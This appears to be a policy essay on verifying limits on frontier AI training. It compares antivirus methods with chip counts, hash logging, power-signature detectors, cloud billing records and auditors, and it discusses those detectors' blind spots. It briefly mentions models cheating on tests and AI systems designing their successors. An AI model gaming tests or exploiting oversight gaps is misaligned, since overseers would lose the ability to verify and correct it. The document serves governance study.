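Antivirus products also use a file's reputation, such as how many people have it, how long it has existed and who published it. This works because each malware variant typically reaches few computers and soon disappears, but new software from a small company also has few users and a short history. When AV-Comparatives reports false alarms, some antivirus companies reply that the software was too new and that they had not yet approved it.

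### Listing what is allowed

All these methods try to recognise bad programs. An allow-list, or whitelist, instead specifies which programs may run, and the computer blocks everything else. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes this as a way to stop malware and other unauthorized software.

| | List of bad programs | List of approved programs |
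|---|---|---|
| Question about each program | Do we know it is bad? | Has somebody approved it? |
| A program nobody has seen before | Runs | Does not run |
| Usual mistake | Misses new malware | Stops new harmless software |
| When the work is done | After somebody finds malware | Before anyone uses a program |

A shop's till may need only a few dozen programs, and its owner can list them without knowing anything about the billion or so malicious files in circulation. A new malware variant is blocked however different it looks, because it is not on the list. Checking the list is also decidable, since the computer only compares fingerprints or digital signatures. The people who decide which programs to approve have to make the difficult judgement instead.

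Allow-lists work well on tills, cash machines and factory controllers, which do the same few jobs for years. Phones use a looser version. An iPhone normally runs only apps signed through Apple's system, and Apple reviews most of them before the public can install them. Allow-lists work badly on a programmer's computer, because the programmer creates a new program every few minutes. Attackers can also misuse approved programs. In the last quarter of 2025, misused legitimate Windows programs became the most common starting point for malware on the computers that WatchGuard protects.

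### How far the comparison with AI training holds

A list of known training programs would be a poor basis for a ban on AI training. Engineers constantly rewrite training code to fix faults or make it faster, so signatures would go out of date even if nobody tried to evade them. Signatures could help enforce a narrower ban on particular published models. A company that rents out computers could compare customers' files with fingerprints of the banned weights, which would find exact copies but not models that somebody had trained further.

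Frontier training differs from malware mainly in its cost. A criminal can produce another variant for almost nothing, and the variant needs little computing power to do damage. An AI developer can also rewrite training code cheaply, but running it still takes roughly the same number of operations unless the new code uses a more efficient method. Each run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. An operation count or an electricity meter therefore measures something much harder to change than the appearance of a file.

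The small number of frontier runs also makes individual review possible. Spending 1,000 hours on each of the 81 models forecast to pass 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028 would take about 45 full-time staff if all 81 arrived in one year. By contrast, one hour on each malicious file that Kaspersky finds would take 500,000 hours a day. Licensing, the legal equivalent of an allow-list, is therefore much more practical for frontier training than for software in general. Officials would have to approve projects, sites and total amounts of computation, because a list of approved programs would be as useless in an AI laboratory as on a programmer's computer.

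In other respects, detection is harder for AI than for malware. People usually install antivirus software because they want it to work, and they let it inspect their files. In a data centre that trains frontier models, the owner of the machines might be the suspect and also control the logs. The high protection rates in antivirus tests all come from computers whose owners cooperated with the software.

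Antivirus companies also have an enormous supply of confirmed malware to build and test their products with. Nobody has 10,000 confirmed examples of forbidden frontier training, so a detector's makers could count its false alarms on ordinary training runs but could only guess how many breaches it would miss. They could create artificial examples, but a detector might do well on those and badly on a real case, just as PC Tools did well only on familiar samples. A fair trial would use examples the makers had never seen, preferably designed by somebody else.

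Antivirus companies can learn from their failures because most malware harms a limited number of people, and samples from its victims are used to protect everyone else. People who fear that one training run could cause a global disaster cannot rely on learning this way. A rule meant to prevent the first such run has to use something officials can check without having seen a previous example, such as the run's size or whether anyone approved it.

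Small training runs are more like malware. Retraining a published model with 10²¹ operations, as the gang in the earlier table did, costs roughly $1,400. Many people could afford that, and officials could not review every case. As training methods become more efficient, many people will be able to afford larger runs too. A licensing office designed for a few dozen large companies would then receive applications from many small ones, most with no track record.

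## Detect forbidden AI work in a data centre

A licence for a large training run is useful only if officials can check what the developer's chips are doing. They would learn little from touring the data centre, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' queries or forecast the weather. Officials therefore have to rely on measurements and records, which show a computation's size much better than its purpose.

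### What an overseer can observe

| Evidence | Size of the computation | Training or inference | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours of use | Upper limit on operations | A hint: frontier training occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks | Nothing |
| Electrical power | Rough estimate of how hard the chips worked | Often clear from the rhythm | Nothing |
| Network traffic | Which machines worked together | Patterns differ, and serving customers needs constant outside traffic | Very little |
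| Job records | Chips and hours for each job | The owner's description | The owner's description |
| Snapshots of a model's weights | Operations so far, if the developer's records explain the snapshots | Weights change during training and stay fixed during inference | Clues from the training data and the model's abilities |

The number of chips rented and the length of the rental are enough to clear many customers without inspecting their code. If a company rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, or about twice as many 8-bit ones, so the company cannot have broken a limit of 10²⁶ with them. But if a company rents 100,000 H100s for the same period, these figures can't show whether it broke the limit or ran a chatbot.

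This arithmetic requires a reliable count of chips. An agreement has to specify which types to include. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. Officials also need to know that an owner still has the chips in its records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video inspections of data centres and the newer idea of asking owners, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips.

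### Checking a declared training run

The first detailed proposal for checking what chips had done came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). It relies on hashes, the kind of fingerprint that antivirus companies calculate from files. The check has five steps:

1. At random times, software built into each chip calculates a hash of the weights in the chip's memory and stores it. The developer keeps the weights.
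2. The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with a register of owners, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer produces the transcript that led to each hash. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that the results nearly match.
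5. Inspectors compare the transcript with the law. They can check the number of operations, the kind of data, or the finished model's score on a test.

Inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose a run used 1 per cent of an owner's chips, and each of those has a 95 per cent chance of holding a relevant hash. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.95 per cent chance of holding one. The chance that inspectors find no such hash on *n* randomly chosen chips is 0.9905ⁿ, which falls below 10 per cent at 242 chips, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million.

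Smaller runs use a smaller share of the chips, so catching them takes more inspections. Shavit calculated how many H100s inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end:

| Operations in the run | One owner with 100,000 chips | 10 million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
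| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough to detect runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, on chips three times as fast as the H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

Parts of the scheme did not exist in 2023. The fourth step needs a test that accepts genuine transcripts and rejects false ones, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future research. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from the logging. Many chips already sold also lacked the necessary security features.

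### What cloud providers already record

A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed using records that already exist. Companies that rent out computers know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. These billing records are hard for customers to alter. The companies also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep their equipment running, and some record how busy each chip is. Cloud companies normally do not look at customers' code or data.

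Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider start with the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. The provider would verify their identities, ask them to declare what they are running, and compare the declaration with an automated classification of the job. If the two didn't match or the classification was uncertain, the provider would investigate. It could also withhold chips until a customer showed that a regulator had approved the run.

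This gives regulators a source of information other than the developer, but only when the developer rents its computers. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself.

### Telling training from inference

More recent proposals combine several kinds of evidence so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers, some built into chips, some using separate equipment and some relying on staff. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops one that monitors the cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The overseer hashes and timestamps everything that crosses it, and can later ask the owner to show that the declared jobs account for that traffic. This can expose undeclared work, but someone must separately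 decide whether the declared work is legal.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to recognise a job from its physical effects by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Training stands out mainly because the chip briefly draws less current while it updates the model's weights, a step limited by the speed of memory. Inference has no such step. An overseer can own the probe, and so need not trust readings from the operator's software.

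A meter for a whole building records a slower pattern. During large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The program needs only two meter readings a second.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns from recordings of the current drawn during the operator's declared work, rather than from examples of forbidden training. It raises an alarm when the current looks different from those recordings.

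The published results come from quite different tests:

| Study | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers using *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) data | Labelled jobs (3,430 in all) from one university system, running ten types of neural network | 95% accuracy in telling the types apart |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
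| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute recordings of a data centre's power | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson | 8.8 hours of declared work on one H200 | One false alarm |

Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models that were not in its training data, which makes their result more convincing. But they and Kimpson each used a single chip, and the test of a whole building was a simulation. Accuracy measured on cooperative users may not hold for uncooperative ones.

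None of these detectors distinguishes legal from illegal work. The building's meter detects only a regular cycle, not training itself, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large batch of inference jobs could produce a similar cycle.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose data centres run 100,000 large jobs in a year, 10 of which are forbidden. If a detector catches 99 per cent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legal ones, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. An inspector who responds to an alarm will therefore find a legal job about 99 times out of 100.

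The general formula is

share of alarms that are true = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of forbidden jobs that the detector catches, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate, the share of all jobs that are forbidden. Here b is only 0.0001, so even a small f produces far more alarms than the forbidden jobs do.

Inspectors can improve the odds by examining fewer jobs or by adding another check. Suppose only 500 of the jobs, including all 10 forbidden ones, are large enough to matter. Suppose also that a second check has the same error rates as the detector, but its errors are independent of the detector's.

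| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 100,000 jobs | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| One detector, 500 largest jobs | 9.9 | 4.9 | 67% |
| Two independent checks, 100,000 jobs | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Two independent checks, 500 largest jobs | 9.8 | 0.05 | 99.5% |

Both improvements depend on assumptions. If four of the forbidden jobs were too small to be among the 500, no detector would examine them. Two checks based on the same rhythm in the power supply would probably be wrong about the same jobs, so the second would add little. Comparing the alarm with the developer's job records would be better because the records are a different kind of evidence.

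Observing for longer also helps, by reducing false alarms. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at every site. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's recordings into one decision, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

Monitoring each chip separately makes the problem worse. Kimpson's chip produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too little evidence to establish a rate. But if every chip in a group of 10,000 behaved the same way, inspectors would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to ignore alarms unless many chips triggered them at once. The recordings of declared work also have to be complete. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A research laboratory that tries something new every day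 would find it hard to supply a complete set.

The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If an official only requests records, and each request takes two days, 1,010 alarms would occupy about nine full-time staff for a year, which a regulator could manage. If each alarm automatically stopped the job, the same detector would interrupt 1,000 legal projects to stop 10 illegal ones. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

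A regulator would also struggle to prove that a detector was good enough. If all 100,000 jobs were checked once, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms to be true. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, testers would have to run the detector on about 30,000 legal jobs without a false alarm. People who fear a single disastrous run will worry more about misses. A detector that catches 99 per cent of forbidden jobs still has nearly a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one out of ten forbidden jobs.

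### Why scale is easier to verify than self-improvement

Suppose three companies each use 1,000 chips for a week to train a coding model further. The first will sell the model to banks. The second wants to find out whether the training stops the model from cheating on tests. The third will put the model in charge of designing its successor. The three jobs could have the same code, data, power use and number of operations, in which case an inspector could not tell them apart even with a perfect set of snapshots. The third job is part of recursive self-improvement (RSI) only because of what the company does with the model afterwards.

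The work of AI research agents is also hard to recognise, because it is inference. A chip performs much the same operations whether an agent is writing software for a bank or code to train the next model. An overseer could tell the difference by reading the agent's instructions and output. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using software to classify that text, as many AI companies already do to detect misuse. But at a company whose staff use agents for AI research all day, the classifier would flag most of the work. Whether any of it was illegal would then depend on details such as who had approved the next model.

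Even the distinction between training and inference is becoming less useful. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction as developers use more inference.

Research can also require few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. Testing whether an idea works at a larger scale takes many more chips, so inspectors are more likely to notice it. Scher concludes that most realistic limits on research would be hard to enforce by classifying what chips do.

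### Evidence from records and people

If officials cannot tell from the chips what a job is for, they have to learn it from the company. They can start by requiring a declaration for every large job. An inspector then only has to check whether the job matches its declaration. A false declaration can be an offence in itself, which prosecutors could prove without settling what RSI means. Scher also suggests that companies register research plans in advance, which would prevent accidental breaches and make it harder for a company to later claim that it misunderstood the rules.

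Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on AI research, many with precedents in other industries. Several employees from different divisions could sign a statement that their company is doing no forbidden work, much as US chief executives certify company accounts. This is cheap, but Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. Auditors who work inside the company would see more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. California's proposed Assure Act would place outside auditors in AI companies, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

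Auditors can interview staff as well as read logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question people who work at a facility. An engineer can explain why the company started an experiment, and auditors can compare the answer with messages from that week.

Interviews work only if the staff know the answers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an Anthropic employee who on some days realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They propose that auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of them would have to understand each important part, including the design and how the code behaves, but nobody would have to explain the model's inner workings. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until somebody understood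 it. This would give auditors better-informed people to interview and test whether people understand the AI research they approve.

Whistleblowers can reveal work that a company never declared. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An international agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from this fairly small group, and any recruit might report it.

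That advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people. But people usually give agents written instructions, and agents can record every step they take. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring employees. At a declared site, automated research could therefore leave better evidence of its purpose than a conversation between two engineers does.

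### Checking a cap on a share of computing

California's proposed cap on the share of computing power used for RSI would require inspectors to measure that share accurately, which is a different statistical problem from finding a few hidden jobs. Forbidden runs are rare, but a large AI company might legally use a fifth of its computing power for RSI.

Classification errors can distort the measurement. Suppose RSI computing is truly 20 per cent of a company's total, and a classifier correctly flags 95 per cent of it but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of everything else. The measured share would be 0.95 × 20 + 0.10 × 80 = 27 per cent, so the company would appear to break a 25 per cent cap that it had obeyed. Inspectors who knew both error rates could correct the figure: (27 − 10) / (95 − 10) = 20 per cent. They would have to examine some jobs by hand to learn those rates.

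Auditors could also do without the classifier by choosing 400 chip-hours at random from a month's work and using logs and interviews to decide what each was for. If one type of work took up 20 per cent of the month's chip-hours, they could estimate its share to within about four percentage points. With 1,600 chip-hours, the margin would be two points. Becker's bill would require independent verification of companies' monthly safety reports, according to The San Francisco Focal. The verifiers could do this sampling.

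Declarations, auditors and sampling could therefore be enough for a company that gives inspectors full access, provided the law says how to classify each job. They would not settle whether a training run counts as RSI if agents wrote its code. In the earlier example of an invented company, the answers to such questions moved the share from 8 to 50 per cent, far more than any sampling error could. The audit would also need a complete list of the company's computers, including rented ones, because leaving some out could raise or lower the share.

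### Trade secrets and scattered computers

AI companies will object that inspectors could leak their weights, code and data, which are worth billions of dollars and may include customers' private information. Several proposals try to limit what inspectors see. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer would hand over only hashes at first. Inspectors would repeat parts of the training on separate computers that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, and would learn only whether the run passed. Scher suggests that an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations, though somebody would have to check that the system worked properly.

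Physical measurements can also expose confidential information, since researchers have used similar signals to recover details of models. But inspectors may not need very detailed recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did almost as well after they reduced the number of measurements 256-fold. Auditors and interviewers are harder to restrict because they remember what they learn, so they would need duties of secrecy like those of tax officials. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

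Another objection is that one project's computing may be spread across many sites with different owners, each of whom sees only a small part. Shavit proposes sampling chips from all owners as if they were one. Detecting a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would then take about 6,000 inspections a year worldwide, which is practical, but detecting a run the size of GPT-3's would take 2.4 million. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record the speed of the computing available to each customer as well as the total, because a high speed can justify a closer look before any single provider's total reaches the limit. Providers would have to share those records with a regulator who could add them up.

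These replies work only for sites that officials know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for limits on AI research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments request a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site in another country, and that country has no right to refuse. No government has ever requested one.
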